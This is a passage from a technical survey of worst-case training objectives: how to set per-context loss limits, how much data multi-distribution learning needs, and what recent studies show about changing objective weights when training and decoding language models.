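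Relative improvement is more sensitive to estimation error because it divides by an estimated difference. Han and colleagues show that this error reduces worst-case relative improvement by at most a constant times e/Δ, where e is the largest error in estimating a group's losses and Δ is the smallest possible gain over the baseline in any group. Their theorem requires e to be below Δ/4. If Δ is 0.02, e must be below 0.005, which takes about 40,000 examples per group if e is roughly 1/√n.

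The choice of baseline can also change the answer. If the baseline's loss in context 1 were 0.7 instead of 0.5, the worst relative improvement would still be 67% for X but would rise to 75% for Y, so Y would win. Han and colleagues accept this dependence and argue for a baseline with a clear meaning, such as the average outcome. They advise against using an existing compromise between the groups, because the possible gains would then partly reflect earlier modelling choices.

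### Adjustments for small groups

Even raw losses need an adjustment if training data from some contexts are scarce, because a low training loss in a small group is less reliable. Sagawa and colleagues add an allowance to each group's training loss and minimise

max over groups of (training loss in group g + C/√n_g),

where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant that the developer tunes. The allowance is a rough estimate of how much higher the loss will be on new inputs. With C = 2, it is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.027 for a group 100 times larger. To score equally, the small group needs a training loss 0.24 lower.

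They tested this with group DRO and a strong penalty on the parameters:

| Dataset | Worst group, without | Worst group, with | Average, without | Average, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 84.6% | 90.5% | 96.6% | 93.7% |
| CelebA | 86.7% | 87.8% | 93.5% | 93.4% |

On Waterbirds, the adjustment removed more than a third of the worst group's errors but lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points. There was less to gain on CelebA because the gap between training and test accuracy varied less across groups. The choice of C also matters. On Waterbirds, C = 2 balanced the groups' validation accuracies, while C = 4 overcompensated and reduced accuracy on the larger groups.

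Constants like these make no difference under a fixed weighting, but they can change which group has the largest total. Unlike the best attainable loss, which regret subtracts, they shrink towards zero as data accumulate. The adjustment corrects a measurement without changing the underlying requirement.

Agarwal and Zhang's scaled version of minimax regret treats unreliable estimates in the opposite way. It divides each context's regret by a number that is larger for contexts that the training data represent poorly. This reduces those contexts' influence and protects well-represented contexts from their noise. The scaling works best when one model is optimal in every context, because then good performance in one context doesn't require worse performance in another. A developer who worries most about failures in small groups would probably want Sagawa and colleagues' adjustment instead.

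### Choosing the scale by choosing limits

Each of the three scales amounts to a rule that turns one number, s, into a limit for every context. Raw loss sets every limit to s. Regret sets each limit to the best attainable loss plus s. Relative improvement sets it to the baseline loss minus a fraction s of the possible gain. Tightening s until only one of X and Y still passes gives the same winners as before:

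| Scale | s | Limit in context 1 | Limit in context 2 | Model that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw loss | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | X |
| Regret | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.15 | Y |
| Relative improvement | 2/3 | 0.37 | 0.20 | X |

A developer can state the limits directly instead of using the rule. Limits of 0.35 and 0.25 admit X and exclude Y, while limits of 0.45 and 0.10 do the reverse. Subtracting each limit from its loss gives the shifted minimax problem from the threshold requirement. The scale no longer affects which models are acceptable, because applying the same increasing function to a context's loss and its limit doesn't change whether the loss is within the limit, even if each context has a different function.

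This holds only for functions of the same expected loss. Error rate is not a function of average log loss, so a limit on one can't replace a limit on the other. If people care about wrong diagnoses, the limit should be on wrong diagnoses, even if training uses log loss.

The best attainable losses are still useful as a check. Słowik and Bottou recommend estimating them first and deciding whether they would be acceptable. If not, no single model can be acceptable either, and the developer should look for better data or a better model before trying group DRO. Passing this check doesn't guarantee that a single model can meet every limit. In the example, limits of 0.35 and 0.10 are each attainable, but neither X nor Y meets both.

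Someone then has to choose the limits, since they can't be derived mathematically. An engineer can report which combinations of losses are attainable and how much tightening one limit would raise losses in the other contexts. But the people accountable for the errors and the patients affected by them should decide whether a 10% error rate is tolerable in a rural clinic when the city hospital gets 3%. Choosing regret or relative improvement as a default also answers that question, but with a formula that those people may never have seen.

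## How much data a worst-case guarantee needs

A limit on a context loss is a limit on an expected value, which a developer can only estimate from examples. A model can look acceptable on a few examples from a context and still fail there, and each added context is another chance for this to happen. Even so, research on multi-distribution learning shows that the amount of data needed doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of contexts, as long as the developer can choose during training which contexts to collect data from.

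Sample complexity is the total number of examples, across all contexts, that an algorithm needs to come within ε of the smallest worst-context loss with high probability. Loss here means the error rate. Sample complexity depends on ε, the number of contexts k, and the VC dimension d, which measures how flexible the allowed models are. For example, linear classifiers with 999 features and a constant term have d = 1,000.

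For one context, learning takes about d/ε² examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. If some allowed model makes no errors, about d/ε is enough, because a single mistake then rules a model out, and a model with an error rate of ε makes one in about 1/ε examples. By contrast, telling an error rate of 25% from one of 25% + ε takes about 1/ε² examples, because chance variation hides small differences.

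Learning k contexts separately therefore takes about dk/ε² examples. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (Peng, 2023) notes that the same number is needed for every allowed model's training error to be close to its true error in every context. The best algorithms for a shared model need only about (d + k)/ε². With d = 1,000, k = 50 and ε = 0.05, that is 420,000 examples instead of 20 million. One context alone would take 400,000, so the other 49 add only 20,000.

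### When a perfect model exists

In *Collaborative PAC Learning* (2017), Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues first found such a saving in a special case. They imagined k hospitals that serve different patients but want to predict the same disease, and assumed that some allowed model predicts correctly for every patient.

Suppose we train a model on an even mixture of the contexts until its average error is at most ε/4. Then at most half of the contexts can have an error above ε/2. Testing the model on about 1/ε examples from each context shows where it works. We can set those aside and repeat with the rest, so 50 contexts take at most six rounds.

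This procedure gives different contexts different models, and a model from a later round may fail in contexts that we set aside earlier. To get a shared model, Blum and colleagues keep sampling from every context and group the contexts by how many of the models so far have failed there. By the end, at least 60% of the models have an error of at most ε/6 in any given context, and the shared model answers by a majority vote of all the models. The vote is wrong only when at least half of the models are wrong, and those must include at least a sixth of the low-error models. The vote's error is therefore at most 6 × ε/6 = ε.

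A worst-case guarantee across k contexts takes about ln k times as much data as learning one context if each context has its own model, and about ln² k times as much if they all share one. Chen, Zhang and Zhou (2018), in *Tight Bounds for Collaborative PAC Learning via Multiplicative Weights*, reduced the factor for a shared model to ln k. They also argued that this factor is unavoidable, but Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao later reported a small error in the proof.

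These factors describe growth for large k. With 50 contexts, the original algorithm for a shared model trains 74 models, and its proof allows for 74² = 5,476 sets of examples. Learning each context separately takes 50 sets.

### When every model makes mistakes

*Improved Algorithms for Collaborative PAC Learning* (Nguyễn and Zakynthinou, 2018) also covers problems where no model is perfect, but its algorithm guarantees only that the model's error in its worst context is at most about twice the lowest achievable. If the lowest achievable worst-context error is 20%, the algorithm could return a model with about 40%.

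*On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, 2022) removed this factor of two for randomised models. It uses the game between a learner and an adversary, in which the learner needs one new example at each step and the adversary needs one from each of the k contexts. The adversary reuses its k examples for k steps in a row, so a step needs two new examples on average instead of k + 1. With N allowed models, the total is about (ln N + k ln k)/ε² examples, so the number of contexts adds to the data needed for learning instead of multiplying it.

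Most model classes are infinite, however. To handle them, Haghtalab and colleagues needed roughly dk/ε extra examples to build a finite substitute for the class. Awasthi and colleagues avoided this step, but their algorithm collects about d/ε² new training examples in each of about 1/ε² rounds. In 2023 they posed the question of whether (d + k)/ε² was achievable, apart from logarithms, as an open problem. Two independent papers showed that December that it was:

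| Method | Rate | Examples for d = 1,000, k = 50, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Each context separately | dk/ε² | 20 million |
| Haghtalab and colleagues | (d + k)/ε² + dk/ε | 1.42 million |
| Awasthi and colleagues | d/ε⁴ + k/ε² | 160 million |
| *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* and Peng | (d + k)/ε² | 420,000 |

No algorithm can improve on the last rate by more than logarithmic factors. That rate applies to randomised models, and a single deterministic model from the class can need far more data, as the earlier lower bound shows.

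Peng reaches this rate by narrowing the range of the losses. The number of rounds in the game grows with the square of the gap between the highest and lowest context losses. A first run with a looser tolerance of √ε, which needs less data, finds models whose loss in every context is at most √ε above the best worst-context loss. After an adjustment for unusually low losses, the gap is about 2√ε instead of 1, which cuts the number of rounds from about 1/ε² to 1/ε. The improved algorithm can then be used for the first run of a better one. Repeating this reduces the total data needed from 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε³, then to 1/ε^(8/3), and eventually close to 1/ε². The drawback is the amount of computation, which *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* describes as exponential.

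### Collecting more data where the weights rise

The algorithm in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* saves data by reusing its training examples from round to round. Suppose it starts with 420,000 examples spread evenly over 50 contexts, so each context has 8,400 examples and a weight of 0.02. It fits a model, raises the weights of the contexts where the model does badly, and fits the next model to the same examples with the new weights.

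It collects more training data only when some context's weight reaches twice the level that its existing data was meant for. It then tops up the contexts in proportion to the highest weight each has had. If one context climbs gradually to 0.4 while the others never exceed 0.02, the top-ups happen when its weight reaches about 0.04, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.32. That context ends up with about 134,000 examples, and the total is about 546,000. Each round also uses a few fresh examples to update the weights, with more from contexts whose weights have been high.

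Reusing examples is risky because the old examples helped determine the current weights. The proof therefore requires the estimates to be accurate for all models and all weightings at once. On a finite sample, there are effectively about e^d models and e^k weightings, so there are about e^(d+k) combinations. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of combinations, so it scales with d + k instead of dk.

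The proof also limits how many contexts ever reach a large weight. If every context took a turn at a weight near 1, each would need a full-sized dataset and the saving would disappear. The updates are small and the learner adjusts to each one, so a context takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds to climb from a weight of 1/8 to 1/4. The run lasts about (ln k)/ε² rounds, and at most eight contexts can have a weight of 1/8 or more at once, so only about ln k contexts can ever reach 1/4. A longer argument covers smaller weights.

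The figure of 420,000 is a rate, though, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that this many examples are enough. It bounds the sum of the contexts' highest weights by a multiple of ln⁸(k/(δε)), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. With k = 50 and δ = ε = 0.05, the logarithmic factor is about 90 million, but the sum can't exceed 50 because no weight exceeds 1. With the constants the paper specifies, the algorithm would collect about 300 trillion examples before fitting its first model. It might work with far fewer, but a developer with 50 contexts can't use this theorem to decide how many to collect.

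### What a fixed dataset loses

At the start, the developer doesn't know which contexts will be difficult, or which are so similar that data from one will also serve another. A budget set in advance has to give each context enough examples in case it turns out to be the difficult one. Awasthi and colleagues note that, for this reason, datasets sampled in advance need at least on the order of dk/ε² examples in the worst case. In the running example, that brings the requirement back to 20 million. A fixed dataset can be smaller if the contexts are similar.

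For a dataset that already exists, Diana and colleagues prove that the gap between a group's training error and its true error is, with high probability, at most a constant times

√((ln(1/δ) + d ln n_i) / n_i),

where n_i is the number of examples from group i. The smallest group therefore determines the bound for the worst-context loss. With d = 10 and δ = 0.05, the expression is 0.03 for a group of 100,000 and 0.27 for a group of 1,000. Collecting another million examples from the larger group leaves the 0.27 unchanged.

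The bound holds for every allowed model at once, so changing the weights during training doesn't change it either. It shrinks at nearly the same rate as the allowance C/√n_g that Sagawa and colleagues add to each group's loss. For the 56 waterbirds on land in their training data, the expression is 0.35 even with d = 1.

### How often the developer must go back for data

Sampling on request is slow if each request means asking a hospital to label more scans. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* examines how much of the saving in data remains if the developer can collect it only a few times.

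A simplified version of its hard case has 100 non-overlapping contexts and a perfect model. One context needs 10,000 examples, ten need 1,000 each, and the other 89 need 100 each. The developer doesn't know which is which, and can't tell the two harder kinds apart until a context has supplied about 1,000 examples.

| Rounds | Plan | Total examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 from every context | 1,000,000 |
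| 2 | 1,000 from every context, then 10,000 from the hardest | 110,000 |
| 3 | 100 from every context, 1,000 from each of the remaining 11, then 10,000 from the hardest | 31,000 |

In general, when a perfect model exists, about (d k^(2/r) + k)/ε examples collected over r rounds are enough, and the number required grows at least as fast as d k^(1/r), apart from logarithms and a factor of r. The full saving takes about ln k rounds, but four rounds already reduce the factor of k to √k. This helps a developer who can manage a second or third round of labelling but not continuous collection.

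Without a perfect model, the algorithm in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* may request data in each of its (ln k)/ε² rounds, or about 1,600 rounds for k = 50 and ε = 0.05. A "lazy" version collects enough data for higher weights than the current ones and requests more only when the weights exceed what that data covers. It needs about √k requests whatever the value of ε, or about seven for 50 contexts, again ignoring logarithms. It also keeps the (d + k)/ε² rate.

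It is not known whether the number of requests can grow only logarithmically with k and 1/ε. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* gives a reason to doubt it. Most current algorithms use their data only to fit models to mixtures and measure the errors. In an abstract version of the problem that captures this approach, the number of rounds must grow as a power of k when ε is small. This bound might not apply to Peng's algorithm, because it also uses data to discard models.

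### The cost of checking each context

Adding contexts requires little extra data when a perfect model exists, and also when the labels can be arbitrary. *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) shows that this does not hold for a case in between, where one allowed model is the best possible in every context but each label disagrees with it with some probability below one half.

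In a single context, this noise does little harm. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, learning still takes only about d/ε examples. With k contexts one would hope for (d + k)/ε, but Hanashiro and colleagues prove that the requirement is at least of order

d/ε + k · min(1/ε², d/ε).

For d = 1,000 and k = 50, again ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives:

| ε | Hoped-for rate | Lower bound | Each context separately |
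|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 21,000 | 40,000 | 1 million |
| 0.01 | 105,000 | 600,000 | 5 million |
| 0.001 | 1.05 million | 51 million | 50 million |

At ε = 0.05 the extra cost is modest. By ε = 0.001, sharing data between contexts no longer helps.

The proof connects learning to testing. Suppose we want to test whether a proposed model is within ε of the best in a context where a quarter of the labels are wrong. We could measure its error directly and check whether it is 25% or 25% + ε, which takes about 1/ε² examples. Or we could first learn a good model from about d/ε examples, then compare the two on the same new data. Much of the label noise cancels in the comparison, so it needs only about 1/ε more examples. Hanashiro and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, no test needs fewer examples than the more efficient of these two methods.

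Their hard case uses a proposed model that always answers "no". In a good context, "no" is the best answer to every input. In a bad context, "yes" is the best answer to d inputs hidden among d² rare ones, which raises the proposed model's error by exactly ε. If at most one of the k contexts is bad and nobody knows which, a tester has to examine all of them.

An algorithm that learns good models for all k contexts would supply the models that each of these tests compares, so the tests would need few additional examples. Since the tests require many examples in total, learning must require many too. This requirement doesn't show up with a single context, because learning it already takes d/ε examples, at least as many as the test. With many contexts, the learner can share the work of learning across them but must still test each one separately.

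Limiting regret rather than raw loss can also require more data. The lower bound above applies even if the models only have to match the best worst-context error. If they must come within ε of the best error *in each context*, and the noise level can be as high as 49%, the requirement also includes a term of order k√d/ε. For ε = 0.01, that is about 158,000 more examples. The extra term arises because the developer doesn't know the best attainable error in advance and, in the hard case, can learn about it only by seeing the same rare input more than once.

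Hanashiro and colleagues allow a different model for each context. Learning a single shared model can't take less data, because their setting already allows the same model to be used in every context. They leave open whether it takes more.

### From the theorems to large networks

These theorems assume that the developer can list the contexts, draw fresh examples from any of them on request, and find the best allowed model for any weighting of the contexts. Each assumption can fail. For example, nobody can get ten thousand new cases of a rare disease on request, and training a large network doesn't reliably find the best model.

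The assumption of limited capacity is the furthest from practice. If a network can fit every labelling of its training inputs, its VC dimension d is at least the number of training examples. The requirement d/ε² then exceeds the available data, no matter how much there is. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* extends its result to Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the models can fit random signs on typical data. Rademacher complexity can be much smaller than the VC dimension suggests, but the developer needs a bound on it for every mixture of the contexts.

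Haghtalab and colleagues tested the idea on neural networks by simulating requests for data from a fixed dataset. Where group DRO multiplies the losses by the weights, their method draws more examples from the contexts with higher weights. The figures are percentages correct in the worst group:

| Training | Dataset | Group DRO | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 76.9 | 86.4 |
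| Standard | CelebA | 41.7 | 88.9 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 66.6 | 70.3 |
| Strong penalty on parameters | Waterbirds | 84.6 | 89.4 |
| Strong penalty on parameters | CelebA | 86.7 | 88.8 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 85.8 | 87.1 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 88.3 | 90.6 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 77.7 | 43.1 |

The CelebA result under standard training is striking, because group DRO needed strong regularisation or early stopping to get close to it. But the fall to 43.1% on MultiNLI casts doubt on the paper's conclusion that resampling is consistently better. The theorems don't explain the gains. No new data arrived during training, and at the same weights the two methods have the same average gradient. The differences probably come from randomness in training and from when training stopped.

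The amount of data needed to test a finished model is much easier to estimate, because it doesn't depend on d. By Hoeffding's inequality, ln(2k/δ)/(2ε²) held-out examples per context are enough to measure every context's error rate to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 50 contexts and δ = 0.05, a margin of 5 percentage points takes about 1,520 examples per context, and a margin of 1 point takes about 38,000. These figures include the constants and apply to a network of any size, provided the developer chooses the model before looking at the test examples.

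## What has happened in language model training

Developers of language models usually face this problem across objectives or tasks rather than hospitals or accents. For example, they want answers that are correct, short and safe, or a model that can both write code and hold a conversation. The average reward for an objective corresponds to the loss in a context, except that higher is better. A model can often infer which context an input comes from and adapt to it, but this doesn't remove a conflict between two objectives, because both apply to the same response.

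Four studies from 2025 and 2026 test fixed and changing weights on language models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters.

### When some objectives improve and others get worse

In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) trained three models of 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems. Each response earned separate rewards of 0 or 1 for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Fixed rules, rather than a learned reward model, assigned these rewards.

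One study trained models for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, comparing equal fixed weights with several methods that change the weights or gradients during training. On some models, every established method improved some objectives while others stalled or fell, a pattern the study calls cross-objective interference. On one of the two Qwen2.5 models, training with equal weights made answers shorter and clearer but quickly reduced accuracy. On the other, a Lagrangian method with targets of 0.9 for the conciseness and clarity rewards kept accuracy high but fell short of both targets. Qwen3-1.7B-Base improved on all three objectives under the same training procedures. The study reports its results as training curves, with no worst-case figure or overall average.

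The usual explanation for such failures is that the objectives' gradients point in opposite directions. Lu and Jiang measured this and found little sign of it. Their own explanation is that a small training step of size η changes the expected reward for objective m by about

η · Cov(r_m, s),

where s is the weighted total score and the covariance is over the model's own responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. An objective improves if the responses with high total scores also tend to do well on that objective.

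An example with three possible responses shows how this can go wrong even when the objectives agree on the best response:

| Response | Accuracy | Conciseness | Clarity | Score at equal weights | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, unclear and correct | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 60% |
| Short, clear and wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 38% |
| Short, clear and correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2% |

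The third response is best on every objective, so it is optimal for any positive weights. But at first the covariance between accuracy and the total score is −0.07, because most of the high-scoring responses are wrong. If each step multiplies a response's probability by e^(ηs) and rescales, accuracy falls from 62% to 37% before recovering as the third response becomes more likely. A run that stops too early or never samples the third response leaves the model worse at mathematics than before.

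So a weighted objective can have the right optimum and still make things worse during training before reaching it. Equal weights cause the fall in this example, but fixed weights of 0.5 on accuracy and 0.25 on each of the others would avoid it, because the first two responses would then tie and only the third would gain.

During training, Lu and Jiang's Covariance Targeted Weight Adaptation (CTWA) tracks each objective's covariance with the training signal and raises the objective's weight whenever the covariance is below a target. A low covariance means that the current updates do too little for that objective. Group DRO instead raises a context's weight when the model performs badly in that context. In the experiments, the weight on accuracy grew much faster than the other two. CTWA gave the most balanced results, though the Lagrangian method was sometimes slightly more accurate.

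The developer still has to set the targets, which were 0.15 for accuracy and 0.08 for each of the others, so choosing targets partly replaces choosing weights. Covariance is also ambiguous, because with 0/1 rewards it approaches zero both when almost every response succeeds and when almost every response fails. A positive covariance predicts only that the next small step will help and doesn't guarantee any particular level of performance.

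One of the baselines makes the error described in the discussion of minibatches. Chebyshev scalarisation should minimise the worst *expected* shortfall, but this version scores each response by its own worst objective. With 0/1 rewards, a response that meets some objectives but not all then scores about the same as one that meets none. This may be why the method collapsed under one of the two reinforcement learning algorithms.

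It is still unclear why Qwen3 avoided the problem. Lu and Jiang give a theorem about when training reaches the best weighted score, but it requires a constant μ to be positive. As published, μ is always negative under the theorem's assumptions. Those assumptions cap the probability of every token, which caps the probability of the best response so tightly that the positive part of μ can't outweigh the negative part.

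### Matching a specialist on every task

*AutoMixAlign* (AMA; Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of minimax regret. It first trains a specialist model on each task's data, then trains one general model to match all the specialists. It trains with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a model to pairs of preferred and rejected responses. On each training example, the general model's excess loss is its loss minus the specialist's, or zero if the general model does better. AMA shifts weight towards the task with the largest average excess loss, either by reweighting the losses or by sampling more data from that task.

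Replacing negative values with zero makes the requirement stricter, because doing better than the specialist on one example can't offset doing worse on another. If the general model is 0.2 worse than the specialist on one example and 0.2 better on another, its ordinary excess loss averages zero, but AMA's version averages 0.1.

The experiments started from a 7-billion-parameter model, Zephyr-7B, and combined data for helpfulness, coding and safety. One baseline summed the loss over all the data, which gives larger datasets more weight. Another sampled each task equally often, and a third averaged the specialists' parameters, a simple form of model merging. Corrado and colleagues report averages over three to five benchmarks. Their scores also show how far each method fell below the best specialist on its worst benchmark, in percentage points:

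| Method | Helpfulness and coding: average | Largest shortfall | Helpfulness and safety: average | Largest shortfall | All three: average | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed loss | 35.1 | 14.4 | 49.4 | 10.7 | 51.0 | 4.8 |
| Equal sampling | 35.5 | 15.8 | 53.2 | 2.1 | 45.0 | 24.5 |
| Averaged specialists | 39.4 | 4.5 | 50.5 | 5.4 | 51.5 | 3.8 |
| AMA, reweighting | 41.8 | 2.4 | 53.5 | 1.4 | 54.4 | 4.1 |
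| AMA, resampling | 40.2 | 6.7 | 53.8 | 0.7 | 53.2 | 3.7 |

Both versions of AMA had higher averages than every baseline in all three experiments, but the worst-case results are less clear. Averaging the specialists had about the same largest shortfall as AMA with all three tasks, and a smaller one than AMA's resampling version with helpfulness and coding.

Neither fixed weighting was reliable. With all three tasks, equal sampling lowered the score on MBPP, a set of programming problems, from 49.9% before training to 27.7%, while the summed loss left it at 50.0%. With only helpfulness and safety, equal sampling came within 0.6 points of the best average. These results are a good argument against trusting a default weighting. They are weaker evidence against a well-chosen one, because they cover only two defaults and not a search over weightings.

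Corrado and colleagues expect a language model to be flexible enough to match every specialist. If it could do so on every training example, changing the weights could only affect how training reaches that point, which fits the view that generalisation matters more than the objective. In the helpfulness and coding experiment, the resampling version ended with a slightly larger excess loss on the helpfulness data than on the coding data, but its largest benchmark shortfall, 6.7 points, was in coding. This mismatch between training loss and benchmark performance also fits that view.

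Resampling can still help when equal sampling would leave most of a large task's data unused. Corrado and colleagues tested this with 10,000 safety examples and ten coding tasks of 250 examples each. Reweighting sampled all eleven tasks equally often, so only about 1,136 of its 12,500 draws were safety examples, and the model's share of non-toxic responses peaked at about 90%. With resampling, which drew more safety data, that share quickly approached 100%.

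The proof for AMA covers only convex losses. Its guarantee for resampling applies to the average loss of all the models produced during training, but a developer deploys only one of them.

### Difficulty groups that move with the model

A developer who has no labelled contexts can group prompts by how hard they are for the model. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* does this with a method named Prompt-GDRO. It trains Qwen3 base models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 14,000 mathematics problems. The baseline, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples four answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the average of the four.

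Prompt-GDRO sorts prompts into ten groups by their recent pass@8, which measures how often at least one of eight answers is correct, and moves prompts between groups as the model improves. Each group's weight is proportional to exp(0.65 S), where S is a moving average of the group's loss. For fixed groups, these are the weights in the gradient of the log-sum-exp objective, the soft maximum described earlier. With ten groups, that objective can exceed the true maximum by up to (ln 10)/0.65, or about 3.5, which is a loose approximation because an error rate, for example, can't exceed 1.

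The loss that sets the weights isn't an error rate, though, because GRPO scores each answer relative to the other answers to the same prompt. If all four are wrong, they all equal the average, so the prompt's loss is close to zero apart from a small KL penalty. A prompt that the model never solves therefore looks as easy as one it always solves, and raising its weight can't help because there is no correct answer to reinforce. This fits the paper's measurements, which show that the weights favoured prompts that were more solvable than the typical one early in training. Favouring those prompts is a sensible use of training effort, but it isn't the same as protecting the worst group.

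The moving groups create another problem for a guarantee. The lowest group contains prompts with a pass@8 below 10%, so its estimated pass rate is always below 10%, however good the model becomes. As the model improves, prompts leave the group. For the 1.7B model, about 45% of prompts were still in the lowest group at the end of training, while for the 8B model the group was almost empty by step 430. A limit on each group's loss only makes sense if the groups don't depend on the model, as with topics or types of user.

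The main results are benchmark scores. AIME, a mathematics competition, had the lowest accuracy of the six benchmarks at every model size:

| Model | Pass@8, GRPO | Pass@8, Prompt-GDRO | Relative gain | AIME accuracy, GRPO | AIME accuracy, Prompt-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 50.74% | 55.68% | 9.74% | 5.42% | 6.88% |
| 4B | 56.31% | 63.70% | 13.13% | 11.25% | 12.92% |
| 8B | 62.04% | 67.60% | 8.96% | 14.38% | 16.04% |

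Pass@8 rose by 5 to 7 percentage points. No benchmark score fell, but AIME accuracy rose by less than 2 points at each model size. Accuracy on the easier MATH 500 rose by almost 13 points for the 1.7B model.

A companion method, Rollout-GDRO, samples more answers to some groups of prompts and fewer to others, keeping the average at four per prompt, without changing the prompts' weights. Its relative gains were 10.64%, 10.59% and 9.20%, about the same as Prompt-GDRO's. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from focusing training on prompts the model can learn from, which doesn't require a worst-case objective.

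The paper reports worst-group accuracy only in a small side experiment on the MATH dataset, without average accuracy alongside it. Worst-group accuracy was 33.9% for GRPO, 37.7% for a simpler form of group DRO and 39.6% for Prompt-GDRO. This is the paper's most direct evidence that changing weights can help the worst group, but even with Prompt-GDRO the model gets most of that group's problems wrong. The paper also includes a convergence theorem, with the caveat that neural networks trained with GRPO don't satisfy its assumptions.

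### Choosing the weights while the model writes

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, leave the language model unchanged and choose the worst-case weights as it generates a response. Their method, RMOD, samples up to 16 candidate continuations, typically 16 tokens long. A second model, trained on scores from learned reward models, predicts the final reward for each objective if the response continues from each candidate. RMOD then minimises the KL-regularised dual function from the discussion of fixed weights and keeps the candidate with the highest weighted prediction. It repeats this for every block of text, so the weights can differ between prompts and within a single response. (*MaxMin-RLHF* protects groups of users instead of objectives.)

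In theory, the resulting policy randomises over continuations and gives every objective with positive weight the same expected reward. The practical version keeps only the top candidate, so it can reject a balanced continuation in favour of one that serves a single objective well, just as no fixed weighting selects C in the three-model table. It can correct the imbalance in later blocks but is not guaranteed to do so.

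RMOD achieved a worst-case reward of 1.27 with the small model gemma-2-2b-it on conversations that test helpfulness and harmlessness. The same procedure with equal weights achieved 1.12, and reinforcement learning on an equal mixture of the two rewards achieved 0.78. With five objectives, equal weights improved the other objectives at the expense of safety, while RMOD raised the lowest reward. With up to ten values, such as autonomy and compassion, RMOD still achieved a higher worst-case reward than equal weights, but the worst-case reward of both methods fell as the number of values grew.

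The advantage was smaller when another language model, GPT-4o, judged the responses. RMOD beat the original model on 59.1% of prompts when responses were compared by the lower of their helpfulness and harmlessness scores, and equal weights did so on 57.6%. With 1,024 prompts, the standard error of each figure is about 1.5 points, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

Generating text this way takes about ten times as long as ordinary generation, almost all of it spent producing and scoring the candidates. Son and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 16,000 of RMOD's responses. The fine-tuned model ran at normal speed, with a worst-case reward of 1.00 and a win rate of 57.9%. This seems a practical compromise, but it moves the requirement back into training, and the weights are no longer recalculated for each new prompt.

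### Better balance or a guarantee

The four studies show that changing the weights can improve the balance, sometimes by a lot. None of them sets a limit for every objective and shows on held-out data that the finished model meets all those limits. A developer who needs 95% of responses to be safe would learn little from a higher worst-case reward, because the reward has no fixed relation to that percentage.

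Learned reward models weaken the claim further. If every learned reward is within e of the true one, the true worst-case reward is within e of the measured one. RMOD's lead over equal weights was about 0.15, so errors of 0.08 in opposite directions would reverse it. The error e also tends to grow as a method searches harder for high-scoring responses, because these include responses that the reward model overrates.

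Son and colleagues' own tests show this happening. They generated several complete responses to each prompt, picked one using the learned rewards, and had GPT-4o judge the result by its worse objective:

| How the response was picked | Win rate with 4 candidates | Win rate with 16 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Highest harmlessness reward | 52.7% | 51.1% |
| Highest worst-case reward | 53.7% | 52.6% |
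| Highest average reward | 54.4% | 57.0% |
| Highest helpfulness reward | 58.2% | 58.5% |

Picking by the worst learned reward did worse than picking by the average, and picking by helpfulness alone did nearly as well as RMOD. The harmlessness reward model was probably the least reliable. An unreliable reward model is especially harmful to a worst-case method, which gives the most weight to whichever reward is lowest, even if that reward is wrong. GPT-4o can be wrong too, so these figures measure disagreement between two learned judges.

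Rules avoid this problem where they can check what matters, such as the answer to a mathematics question. For safety, people would have to label a sample of responses, but the number needed is manageable. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,024 labelled responses per objective are enough to estimate two failure rates to within 4.6 percentage points, with 95% confidence that both estimates are that accurate. A developer could run that check on any of these models after choosing the limits.

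## Whether guarantees reach contexts left out of training

Testing a model on held-out examples covers only the contexts the developer listed. Suppose the training data come from two hospitals. Children make up 20% of patients in the first and 40% in the second, and the model is always right about adults but wrong about a quarter of children. Its error rate is 5% in the first hospital and 10% in the second. Any mixture of the two has between 20% and 40% children, so the error rate there can't exceed 10%. A children's hospital falls outside that range, and the error rate there is 25%, even though the training data included children.

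Researchers call the set of distributions that a robust method protects against its ambiguity set. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* that for group DRO, this set contains only the mixtures of the training groups. For any context outside the set, some pattern of losses over inputs has a higher average in that context than in every training group. (The proof separates the new context from the mixtures with a hyperplane, as in the argument for fixed weights.) Low losses in the training groups therefore can't by themselves guarantee a low loss in the new context.

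A weaker bound sometimes still holds. If no input is more than c times as common in the new context as in some mixture of the listed contexts, the loss in the new context is at most c times the worst loss in any listed context. Children are 2.5 times as common in the children's hospital as in the second hospital, which gives a bound of 25%, the same as the true figure. But if the new context contains inputs that never occur in the listed ones, no finite c meets this condition.

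### Which groups to list

If the developer had listed adults and children as the contexts instead of the two hospitals, the worst-context error would have been 25% from the start, and the guarantee would have covered all three hospitals.

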